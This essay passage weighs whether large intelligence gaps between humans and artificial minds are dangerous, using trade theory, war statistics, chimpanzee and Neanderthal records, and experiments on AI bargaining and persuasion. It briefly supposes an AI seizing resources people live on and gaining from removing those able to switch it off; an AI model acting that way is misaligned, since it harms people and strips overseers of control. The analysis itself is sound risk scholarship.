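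A more serious limit is that the textbook argument compares trading with not trading, and assumes that Ana will still be there either way. She needs food, electricity and somewhere to live, and a stronger party could use those resources too. If the land and electricity that sustain her would yield the mind 500 designs a day, and trading with her gains it 60, the mind does better by taking them as long as doing so reduces its output by less than 440 designs a day. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but that gain can be smaller than what the mind would get from the resources Ana lives on.

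This comparison gets worse for Ana as the gap widens. She can make 20 repairs a day, each worth at most ten designs to the mind, so the mind can't gain more than 200 designs a day by trading with her, however intelligent it becomes. The amount it could gain by using her land and electricity itself has no such limit, and may grow each time the mind improves. The invasive-species analogy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is most useful here, because an invasive species can ruin native ones without disliking them.

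If Ana sold all her repairs at four designs each, she would earn 80 designs a day. Her landlord could get up to 500 from the mind for the same plot, so he would have a strong reason to end her lease, and nobody would have to break the law. Horses lost their place on farms in much the same way. They could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but the fields that grew their oats could grow something more profitable.

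Unlike a horse, Ana might own the land. She could then rent some of it to the mind and live far better than she ever did by repairing buildings. Since her labour would not protect her but property could, Salib and Goldstein are right to put enforceable property rights near the centre of their proposal. But the mind will respect her title only while it would lose more than it gained by taking the land, and the loss of trade with her would be a very small part of that loss. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from courts that the mind can't ignore, or from other powerful owners who worry that their own land would be taken next.

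## What the record of states, chimpanzees and early humans shows

The bargaining models describe what sensible parties would do, but real ones are not always sensible. Political scientists have counted wars between states of equal and unequal strength, and primatologists have counted killings among chimpanzees. Archaeologists have tried to explain why the Neanderthals vanished soon after modern humans reached Europe. These records don't obviously agree, since very unequal states seem to fight each other less than other states do, whereas chimpanzees mostly kill when they far outnumber the victim.

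### Wars between states

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to see which went to war. The peaceful pairs are needed to calculate how likely equal and unequal pairs are to fight. Suppose that 1,000 unequal pairs fight 20 wars and 100 equal pairs fight 5. Most of the wars are between unequal states, but an equal pair is two and a half times as likely to fight.

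Bremer tested seven conditions, including being neighbours and being about equally strong. Each on its own was generally associated with war in the way theorists had expected. When he considered them together, being neighbours mattered most, and the absence of "overwhelming preponderance" ranked fifth of the six conditions that marked out a war-prone pair. This suggests that very unequal pairs fight less than other pairs, but it is only modest evidence that equality is dangerous, since one state can be twice as strong as another without being overwhelmingly stronger. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) repeated the analysis with newer data and different statistical models and got broadly similar results, although the finding that democracies are peaceful was less secure.

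Researchers usually measure a state's power by combining its population, industry, energy use, soldiers and military spending. There are several rival measures, none of which captures anyone's intelligence. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, reports that they are all strongly correlated, so the choice between them rarely matters much.

The best-known explanation of why equality might be dangerous is power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958 and developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). According to the theory, the strongest state arranges international affairs to suit itself, and states that dislike the arrangement tolerate it while they are weak. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied state grows strong enough to challenge the leader. Germany before 1914 is the usual example. The United States also overtook Britain around that time,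 but without a war. According to the theory, this was because Americans had fewer complaints about the order Britain had built. Other researchers have found support for the theory among the great powers from 1648 to 1815, before most of them industrialised.

This fits the bargaining models fairly well, because they also predict trouble when one side is rising fast or has a share that doesn't match its strength. Near-equality is dangerous in this theory mainly because a rising challenger has to pass through it. Two states that had always been equal and were content with their shares would have little reason to fight.

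The opposing view is that a balance of power keeps the peace, because a state has little to gain by starting an even fight. On this view, weak states should arm themselves or form alliances until no state can dominate. The long stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union fits this view, but the war that broke out in 1914 between Europe's two roughly balanced alliances does not.

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, suspects that both schools have been explaining a coincidence, since equal strength and conflict between neighbours could both result from how the states began. New states tend to appear in clusters, and neighbours that become independent together also develop together, so they stay about equally strong. They are also likely to have unsettled borders. For example, Chile, Peru and Bolivia all became independent between 1818 and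 1825, and in 1879 they went to war over a desert whose border they had long disputed.

Gibler tested this with several measures of the conditions under which states had entered the international system. Allowing for any one of them removed the statistical link between equality and the start of military disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no link between equality and war in the same period. These results don't prove that equality is harmless, because by his own account differences in strength between states hardly change over time. Once he has allowed for how the states began, there may be little variation left to reveal an effect.

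Hegre points out in *Gravitating toward War* that unequal pairs of states look less prone to conflict than equal ones, but powerful states get into more conflicts in general, perhaps because they have more interests and can reach more places. So if one state grows while the other stays the same, the risk of conflict between them rises, even though the pair has become less equal. For deciding whether to let one party pull far ahead, this before-and-after comparison is more useful than comparing equal and unequal pairs, and it slightly favours the near-parity principle.

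### Peace by surrender

Counts of wars also leave out much of what weak states have to fear. In March 1939, German leaders told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that they would bomb Prague if his army resisted. He gave in, and German troops occupied the Czech lands with hardly any fighting. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, so they would not count this occupation.

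The occupation was a complete breakdown of relations by the near-parity principle's broader standard, which includes subjugation, and it happened because one side was so much stronger. Some of the peace between very unequal states may consist of cases like this one, or of cases where the weaker government gives in before anyone threatens it.

The data on wars between states also leave out many of the most unequal encounters of the period, because one party wasn't a recognised state. For example, the standard datasets mostly class the European conquests of African kingdoms in the nineteenth century as colonial wars. Those conquests were often extremely violent, so great inequality looks safe partly because they are left out. Bremer's result is still some evidence about war between recognised states, but it is poor evidence that the weaker party is safe.

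### Killings among chimpanzees

Chimpanzee communities defend territories against their neighbours, but their members usually move around in smaller parties, so a large party sometimes meets a lone stranger. According to the primatologist Richard Wrangham's imbalance-of-power hypothesis, males attack in such cases because they run hardly any risk of injury. Ten of them can hold down and kill a single victim. The killing weakens the neighbouring community and perhaps gains the attackers more food and territory later.

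Some researchers thought humans were to blame for the killings, since people had cut down forests and fed the animals at certain sites. Others thought killing was an adaptive strategy. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, tested both explanations on a combined 426 years of records from 18 chimpanzee communities. They also had 92 years of records from four communities of bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are.

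Researchers counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, in 15 of the 18 communities they studied. Observers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 from strong evidence, such as a body covered in bite wounds, and only suspected the other 53. Among bonobos, there was one suspected killing. Of the 99 chimpanzee killings that observers saw or inferred, 62 had victims from another community, which is 63 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 66). That share is high given that chimpanzees see members of their own community every day and rarely meet anyone else. In the 30 killings between communities for which the researchers knew the numbers on both sides, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of 8 to 1, with ratios ranging from 1:1 to 32:1.

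Chimpanzee communities with more males and denser populations killed more often, while human disturbance made no clear difference. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, where people had barely disturbed the site and had never fed the animals. There were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had changed the most. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill to get rid of rivals when they can do so at little risk to themselves.

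ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* disagrees. It describes a population whose relations with nearby people have long involved crop raiding, poaching and forest loss, and argues that the chimpanzees have adapted their behaviour to these conditions. The objection has some force, because Wilson and colleagues measured disturbance by adding together five weakly related ratings, and the total could hide the effect of one factor, such as hunting. But critics would still have to explain why so many killings happened at Ngogo.

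Later observations are mixed. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* describes a killing in the open, dry Issa Valley in Tanzania, where chimpanzees live at much lower densities than in forests. The attackers greatly outnumbered their victims, as the hypothesis predicts. At Loango in Gabon, however, *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports 0.8 killings a year by a community with only seven or eight adult males. Among long-studied communities, only Ngogo had a higher rate, at 1.38. So the number of males and population density leave much of the variation in killing rates unexplained.

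The ratio of 8 to 1 comes only from encounters in which a chimpanzee died. It shows that most killings involve a large imbalance, but not how often a large imbalance leads to killing. Measuring that would also require counting the times when a big party met a lone stranger and did not kill it. Comparisons between populations help a little. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that chimpanzees with more plentiful and predictable food can travel in larger mixed parties, which makes encounters more even and may be one reason why some populations kill less.

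The ratio also compares only the parties that met on a particular day, not their whole communities. If two communities have twenty males each, eight males from one may still kill a lone male from the other, and the next month the reverse could happen. Chimpanzee killings therefore aren't good evidence that a lasting gap between groups leads to violence, because they can also happen between equal groups. They are better evidence for the danger of surprise attack, which Fearon illustrated with his gunslingers.

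Chimpanzees at Loango have also attacked gorillas. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in which a large group of chimpanzees killed an infant gorilla. An adult male gorilla is far stronger than any chimpanzee, but the chimpanzees outnumbered the gorillas.

Humans need not behave like chimpanzees. In Weiler (2014), *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*, the primatologist Frans de Waal accepts that chimpanzees are naturally violent but points out that bonobos mingle peacefully with their neighbours. He adds that most humans usually trade, intermarry and have parties with their neighbours.

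### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, perhaps a few thousand years after modern humans arrived in Europe. If modern humans were more intelligent, this may be the closest known example of contact between two human groups with a real gap in intelligence, and the less intelligent group did not survive.

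In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) reviewed eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Most held that Neanderthals were worse than modern humans at something, such as language, invention, hunting or making weapons. Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, and deliberately left out later people. This is fair, because lacking technology that was invented later doesn't show lower intelligence.

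They found no good archaeological support for any of the eleven. For example, some researchers had cited the hard-to-make glues of early modern humans in southern Africa as a sign of superior minds. But Neanderthals were gluing stone tools to handles with birch-bark pitch some 200,000 years ago. Making it meant heating bark to between 340 and 400 degrees Celsius without letting air reach it, and they had no pottery to do it in. Neanderthals also used pigments, wore eagle claws as ornaments, and ate birds, rabbits, seafood and plants as well as large game.

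Tools are incomplete evidence about minds, though. If modern humans had better memories or a richer grammar, those advantages might have left no trace in stone or bone, and Villa and Roebroeks claim only that Neanderthals weren't inferior in ways archaeologists can see. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* reports that the anthropologist Chris Stringer, who once believed in a large gap in behaviour, now thinks it has narrowed but not closed. The essay criticises many researchers for continuing to look for a difference because they assume that the survivors must have been superior. That assumption needs evidence of its own, since a population can die out for many reasons other than lower intelligence.

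Neanderthals may have died out because there were too few of them. Their DNA shows little genetic diversity, which suggests small populations, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* argues that abnormalities in one family's bones point to inbreeding. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) surveyed specialists for *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* and found that they tended to regard demography as the main cause of the extinction. The paper needed an *Author Correction* because it had misdescribed the views of two parties to the debate about Neanderthal intelligence.

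"Neutral" population models, which assume that neither group had any advantage, show how one could replace the other by chance. Suppose that a region has room for 100 bands, of which 95 are Neanderthal and 5 are modern human. Now and then a band dies out through bad luck, and an offshoot of another band, picked at random, takes over its land. Eventually one population will occupy the whole region. The probability that it will be the modern humans is 5 per cent, the same as their share of the bands at the start.

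Now suppose that another band of modern humans arrives from Africa every few centuries. If the Neanderthals drive the newcomers to extinction, more will come, but if the Neanderthals die out, nobody can replace them. Given enough time, modern humans are certain to take over, even though they are no better at anything. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the two groups differed in intelligence, though this doesn't prove that they were equally intelligent.

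Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) defend a less neutral explanation in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*. They combined data from archaeological sites with ancient climate simulations and concluded that Neanderthals and modern humans competed because they used similar environments in similar ways. When two populations depend on the same resources, even a small advantage, which need not be intelligence, can eventually lead to the extinction of one of them. The comparison between AI and an invasive species relies on the same process.

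The Neanderthals didn't disappear entirely. In 2014, geneticists estimated that between 1.5 and 2.1 per cent of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals, so Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. Villa and Roebroeks think a growing population of modern humans gradually absorbed a small Neanderthal one. They compare this with the spread of farming through Europe several thousand years ago. Nobody thinks the hunter-gatherers were less intelligent than the farmers who displaced them. In southern Scandinavia, hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for about 1,500 years after farming reached central Europe, and about 16 per cent of maternal lineages in central Europe today come from hunter-gatherers.

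The Neanderthal case is awkward for the near-parity principle whichever side is right about their intelligence. If Neanderthals were much less intelligent than modern humans, their disappearance is a warning about large gaps, though nobody has shown that the gap caused it. If they were about as intelligent, near-parity didn't save them from being outnumbered, and in either case they could have disappeared without a war.

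### Why the records disagree

Even the winner loses a lot in a war between states, while a gang of eight chimpanzees risks very little when it attacks. If attackers weigh likely losses against gains, we would expect both patterns. We would also expect states to behave more like chimpanzees when they can conquer with few losses, which seems to be what happened in much of colonial Africa.

By contrast, *Origins of violence* notes that biologists who study animal contests expect that a mild fight can turn deadly if the prize is valuable or the two fighters are about equally strong. This resembles the finding about states, since two evenly matched opponents may each think they can win and keep going. But the same study compares primate species and finds that those with more mild fighting are not more prone to kill. A chimpanzee gang attack may be closer to an ambush, in which the attackers know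 from the start that they will win, than to a contest that escalated.

A weak state can also make peace by giving up a province or paying tribute. A lone chimpanzee can't offer his attackers the fig trees on the border, and they couldn't trust him to stay away if he did. They also have a motive to kill him that a conqueror often lacks, because his death permanently weakens the rival community. An AI would have a somewhat similar motive if it would gain from removing the only people able to switch it off. How a strong party treats a weak one therefore seems to depend a lot on whether they can make a deal and whether the weak party's existence is itself a threat.

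Wrangham's *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* compares killings within chimpanzee communities to executions among hunter-gatherers. The humans usually agree beforehand that a man deserves to die, then send one person, often a relative of his, to ambush him. The killer runs little risk because he has a weapon and knows that nobody will punish him, so eight attackers aren't necessary and the victim's strength hardly matters. Hobbes was right that the weak can kill the strong, at least among people who can talk to each other.

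None of these records isolates the effect of intelligence. Chimpanzees who attack are about as intelligent as those they kill, and the people who govern strong states are about as intelligent as those who govern weak ones. Neanderthals may or may not have been as intelligent as modern humans, but they were also outnumbered. The records are therefore evidence about whether gaps in power are dangerous, but very weak evidence about whether gaps in intelligence produce gaps in power. Humans' treatment of other animals is a clearer case of what happens when the gap in intelligence is large.

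### A hopeful argument from biology

Some people find that comparison reassuring. They argue that powerful creatures with conflicting aims rarely wipe each other out, and that most settle into a tolerable arrangement. They may cooperate, as people do with bees, which pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys also let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily there. Other creatures may avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most often, one ignores the other, as people ignore plankton. On this argument, a powerful AI with goals unlike ours would probably treat us in one of these ways.

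On this view, even if AI is much more capable than anything in nature, there is no reason to expect catastrophe to be more common than it has been in nature. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one. People might gladly pay ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them, and a very intelligent AI would have no such trouble talking to humans.

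Like Bostrom's example of tall and short people, this shows that forecasts leave out a step if they assume that an agent will destroy anyone it can. But the conclusion depends on counting species, and most species live in the sea or otherwise out of our way. Humans would be in an AI's way if it wanted land and electricity, or if it feared that they would switch it off. The better comparison is with animals that competed with people for land or threatened them. People exterminated the wolf in Britain and hunted the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, to extinction.

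Greater ability also probably changes the odds. As humans have become far more capable over the last few centuries, they have driven other species to extinction faster, mostly without meaning to. The argument includes destructive indifference, which has harmed many rainforest animals and plants, but only as part of a mixture whose proportions will stay the same. A more capable agent uses more land and changes more of its surroundings, so its indifference does more damage. Cooperation may also become less secure, because people protect bees partly because they have no cheap replacement, and a very intelligent agent would be good at finding cheap replacements.

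Finally, the argument's standard for a tolerable outcome is low. According to the argument, an AI might in effect farm humans, but this needn't be a catastrophe, since domestic cats don't have to find their own food. By that standard, chickens would also be doing extremely well, because there are more than twenty billion of them. Under such an arrangement, Ana could be alive and well fed but have lost all her rights.

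## Experiments on partners of unequal ability

Experimenters can measure each partner's ability and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with states or Neanderthals. Psychologists have tested pairs of people on faint images, and more recently researchers have had strong and weak AI agents negotiate over the same goods. Because the participants couldn't hurt each other, these experiments are poor evidence about violence, but they are much better evidence about whether unequal partners gain from each other.

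### Two pairs of eyes

In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahador Bahrami and colleagues tested whether two people judge what they see more accurately together than alone. Two people watched the same two brief displays, and each privately chose which one contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. When the partners were about equally good at spotting the patch, the pair was more accurate than the better partner alone, even if nobody told them which answers were right. But when one partner was much better at it, the pair did worse than that partner alone.

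Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which the partners share only how confident they are, and the pair gives the more confident partner's answer. A person's confidence is the evidence they saw divided by the noise in their vision. Suppose Ana does the task with an enhanced neighbour. Her sensitivity is 0.3 and the neighbour's is 1.0, so her vision is about 3.3 times as noisy. The neighbour sees 1 unit of evidence for the first display, against noise of 1, so their confidence is 1. Ana sees 4 units for the second display, against noise of 3.3, so her confidence is 1.2, and the pair chooses the second display.

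This is a mistake, even though Ana isn't exaggerating her confidence. Most of what she sees is due to chance, so even her unusually strong impressions are weak evidence. A statistician who knew how noisy both partners' vision was would multiply her confidence by 0.3, giving 0.36, and choose the first display.

If the partners' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, a pair that shares only confidence has a sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂) / √2. Combining the partners' evidence also combines their chance errors, and two independent errors of size 1 add up to one of size √2. The pair therefore beats its better member only if the weaker partner has more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of the stronger one's sensitivity. If they also told each other how noisy their vision was, they could weight each report correctly, and their joint sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²). Even a weak partner would then raise the pair's sensitivity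 slightly above the better partner's.

| Stronger partner | Weaker partner | Pair that shares confidence | Pair that shares everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.00005 |

Very unequal pairs in the experiment did much worse than they would have if they had shared everything, and about as well as the confidence model predicts. According to *On the combination of two visual cognition systems using combinatorial fusion*, Bahrami and colleagues compared four models, including one in which partners settle disagreements by tossing a coin, and only the confidence-sharing model fitted the results.

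Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, found the same failure in a new experiment with men who knew each other. The researchers made the partners unequal by adding visual noise to one man's screen. They didn't tell either man, which makes the failure easier to forgive.

But telling people about the gap doesn't seem to be enough. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) measured how much weight people gave their partner's opinion in a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China. Partners gave each other's opinions almost equal weight, whatever the real difference in their ability. They did this even when they got explicit feedback about who was better, and when they could earn money by being accurate together. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests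 that people may do this to avoid conflict, or to share responsibility for a hard decision.

Conversation helps unequal partners a bit. *Does interaction matter?* compared a rule that always follows the more confident partner with letting the pair talk. The rule was as accurate as talking when partners were similarly reliable but less accurate when they were not, so people who talk apparently notice, to some extent, whose confidence to trust.

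These results give the near-parity principle some support, because they show that a partnership can leave its better member worse off than working alone if the gap in ability is wide enough. They are also mildly reassuring. If people tend to treat a less able partner as an equal even when it loses them money, contempt for the less able can't be automatic. However, both partners wanted the right answer, and neither gained by ignoring the other.

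The remedy for the pair's mistakes is to give the weaker partner less weight. At a weight of 0.3, Ana would change the joint answer only when her neighbour was fairly unsure. At a weight of 0.01 she would almost never change it, and listening to her would make the pair only 0.005 per cent more sensitive (last row of the table). This remedy is harder to accept in a legislature than in an experiment on patches of contrast, because people have a right to a say in a legislature. The most accurate way to combine opinions there would take most of that say away from Ana.

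### Teams of different problem-solvers

A more hopeful line of research concerns problems that people solve by building on each other's attempts. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team picked at random from a varied population can beat a team of that population's best individual performers. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* notes that the work has been presented to NASA and cited in a brief to the US Supreme Court, and that some writers use it as part of a case against experts.

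*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes a computer model of team problem solving. Possible solutions with random values are arranged in a circle. A solver looks a few fixed distances ahead, say 1, 4 and 7 places clockwise, and moves if it finds something better. When it gets stuck, the next solver continues from there, and the team stops when nobody can improve on the current solution. The best solvers tend to look the same distances ahead, so they get stuck in the same places, while a randomly chosen team has more ways of getting unstuck.

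Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and it is the theorem that made the claim sound like a law of nature. In plain words, it assumes the following about the population:

- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the team gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver in the population can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

The argument then depends on a very large pool of solvers. Hong and Page reason that as the pool grows, the top performers necessarily become similar. In the limit, the "best" team consists of copies of the single best solver, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. A large enough random team almost certainly includes somebody who can help whenever the others can't make progress, so the team never gets stuck.

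Mathematicians have objected that the theorem proves very little. Without the technicalities, and with some errors corrected, it compares a group that is assumed to succeed with an individual who is assumed to fail sometimes. They add that the theorem is unrelated to the computer experiment, and that the experiment doesn't support the social lessons people draw from it. Romaniega (2023) gives a simpler proof of the theorem and criticises the political theorist Hélène Landemore for misstating it in an argument about the wisdom of groups.

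I think variety may well help real teams, but nobody has proved it mathematically. Whether it helps seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that variety has mattered more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, while ability has tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* adds that random teams are more varied than expert ones only under certain conditions, such as when there are many possible ways to search.

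Even taken at face value, the model supports combining agents that search differently much more than combining agents of unequal ability. Suppose an artificial mind looks 1, 4 and 7 places ahead. If Ana looks only 1 and 4 places ahead, she is a weaker version of the mind and can never improve on the point where it stopped. If she looks only 5 places ahead, she is still the weaker solver, but she will sometimes find an improvement where the mind is stuck. She helps because she searches differently, and her lower ability adds nothing. If the mind then learned to look every distance from 1 to 12 places ahead, she would no longer be useful.

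The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it. But Ana may not be able to tell whether the mind's proposal for a power grid is better than hers, and the mind may want a different grid than she does.

The bioethics paper *Great minds think different* uses Hong and Page's result in a way that fits it better, arguing that parents who can edit genes should not all end up with children who think alike. This supports having musicians as well as mathematicians, but not having some children who are much less intelligent than others. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found that simulated networks did best when agents with different abilities worked side by side, but agents with different abilities need not differ in their overall level of ability.

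### Haggling through unequal agents

In bargaining, unlike in the tasks above, the partners have opposed interests. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. One model acted for a buyer with a budget and another for a seller who knew the wholesale cost, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price. Each model played both roles against every other model.

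Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its user by comparing deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of the copies. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to about 2 per cent more, and sellers with weaker agents got 7 to 14 per cent less.

The sellers' figures compare prices, so the loss of profit could be much larger. A seller who paid 70 for an item and normally sells it for 100 makes 30. If a weak agent sells it for 86, the seller makes 16, just over half as much. The weaker models also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went over its user's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

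These were simulations with models that are now old, and no real buyer lost money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to a real market. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees didn't know about this difference. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to actual exchanges.

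For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

People hardly seemed to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference.

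This matters for the case against large gaps because people who don't know they are losing have no reason to fight. A gap could therefore make one side steadily poorer without causing the violence that Annas and colleagues predicted. That outcome would be closer to the imagined country, where nobody breaks the law and ordinary humans own less every year.

An able partner can also make the total larger, which can make up for a slightly smaller share but not for a much smaller one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), basic models bargaining over supply contracts with each other captured 91.0 per cent of the possible joint value, and the most advanced models captured 98.9 per cent. If a mixed pair captured 95 per cent, a basic agent would do better with the advanced partner as long as it kept more than about 48 per cent of the total, because an equal split with another basic agent would give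 it only 45.5 per cent of the possible value.

Insisting on equal terms is not always in the weaker side's interest. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that groups of humans trading without AI limited their own gains by trading cautiously and following fairness norms such as swapping items one for one.

Better models may not close the gap by themselves, since *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) finds that exploitative patterns persist in bargaining between frontier models. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies proposed by others. The first is to guarantee everyone a basic level of service, and the second is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar capability. The second remedy roughly applies the near-parity principle to shopping. It would prevent a retailer's agent from outwitting Ana, but she couldn't buy anything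 from that retailer unless one of them changed agents.

Giving Ana a better agent seems the more promising remedy. She could then bargain well without becoming more intelligent, as people do when they hire a lawyer. But she would have to trust an agent whose work she couldn't check, and *Project Deal* suggests she might not notice if it served her badly.

### Out-talking the experts

Ordinary humans in the imagined country still have the most votes, but this protects them only as long as others can't persuade them to vote against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Almost 7,000 people had text conversations with a persuader, without being told whether it was human or AI. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a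 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

AI moved participants about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. Randomly chosen online workers moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3, although they had chosen and researched the topics in advance. After about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters reached 9.7, which was not a significant improvement.

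The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People were very bad at telling which persuaders had made things up.

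AI was also better at raising money. Canvassers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for years increased the amount people gave from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Persuasion can get someone what they want without weapons or wealth, so these results are some of the best evidence that a gap in intelligence tends to become a gap in power, which is the first step in the case against large gaps. But most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that spoke to voters the night before an election could still matter a great deal. So might one that spoke to them every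 day, though the experiments didn't test daily conversations.

The slowed-down AI also suggests a remedy that doesn't involve making anybody less intelligent. Parliaments and courts already limit how long each side may speak, and a similar limit on artificial minds might remove much of their advantage in public debate. The limit would be much harder to enforce in private conversations, where most people make up their minds.

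### When the players can change the rules

In all of these experiments, someone other than the participants set and enforced the rules. Haiku's users couldn't lose their right to own a bicycle, however badly their agents bargained. But in the imagined country, the enhanced humans and the artificial minds draft nearly all the legislation, so whoever wins under the present rules can help write the next ones. The bargaining models suggest that this is dangerous for the weak party, which has most to fear from terms that the strong party can revise later.

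The experiments were also too short for small advantages to build up. If two groups started with equal wealth and one group's grew 2 per cent a year faster, that group would have about 2.7 times as much after fifty years. But the losing side might notice long before then and buy better agents, form a union or vote for higher taxes. A week-long market can't show which of these would happen first.

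The gaps in ability were also small. Opus and Haiku are made by the same company, and even the less sensitive observer in a human pair had working eyes. None of the experiments involved a gap as large as the one between humans and mice. Extending their results that far would be risky, because a partner who is slightly useful at a moderate gap may be of no use at a very large one.

People may also treat an artificial partner differently from a human one of the same ability. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) notes that people in experimental games tend to be less generous and cooperative towards AI, though they may respond better if they know that a human benefits from the AI's earnings. So the equal treatment that Mahmoodi and colleagues found between human partners might not extend to artificial ones. An experimenter could test how such relations develop by keeping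 the same unequal players together for months and letting whoever was ahead propose changes to the rules.

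## Whether technology makes unequal intelligence inevitable

No existing society has members whose intelligence differs as much as that of humans and mice, so nobody can run an experiment on one. Whether such a society will ever exist depends on what minds people can build, who pays for them and how quickly others copy them. Hibbard and Levin both expect technology to produce a great variety of minds. Levin is mostly interested in new kinds of mind, while Hibbard predicts that some people will become far more intelligent than others. Hibbard's prediction is the more difficult one for anyone who wants agents to stay close to equal in intelligence.

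### The argument and its premises

Neither of them sets the argument out in steps, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. There are many ways of making minds, and people keep finding more.
2. The makers have different budgets and want different things.
3. A cheap, simple mind is good enough for many jobs.
4. Nobody can stop all of the makers.
5. So there will be agents at many levels of intelligence.

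The first premise looks sound. *Cognition spaces* (2026) cites evidence that cognitive processes arise in single cells, swarms, artificial neural networks and large systems of people and machines. Bownds (2024), in *The Fear of Diverse Intelligences Like AI*, quotes Levin asking why only evolution should ever be able to produce things with goals and the intelligence to pursue them, and it is hard to think of a reason. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that brains explain minds, because otherwise the many detailed matches scientists have found between brain activity and behaviour would be absurd coincidences. He says that if minds have a physical basis, engineers will eventually build artificial ones and then make them bigger.

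The second premise is hardly controversial, since a hospital, an army and a toy company will want different things from a mind and have different amounts to spend on it. The third describes most machines today. Hibbard points out that even a home thermostat contains a simple model of its surroundings. Nobody would pay for a thermostat with far more intelligence than it needs to control the heating. But washing machines contain chips that could do far more than washing requires, because a simpler chip would save the manufacturer almost nothing. If very intelligent minds became that cheap, there would be less reason to make less intelligent ones.

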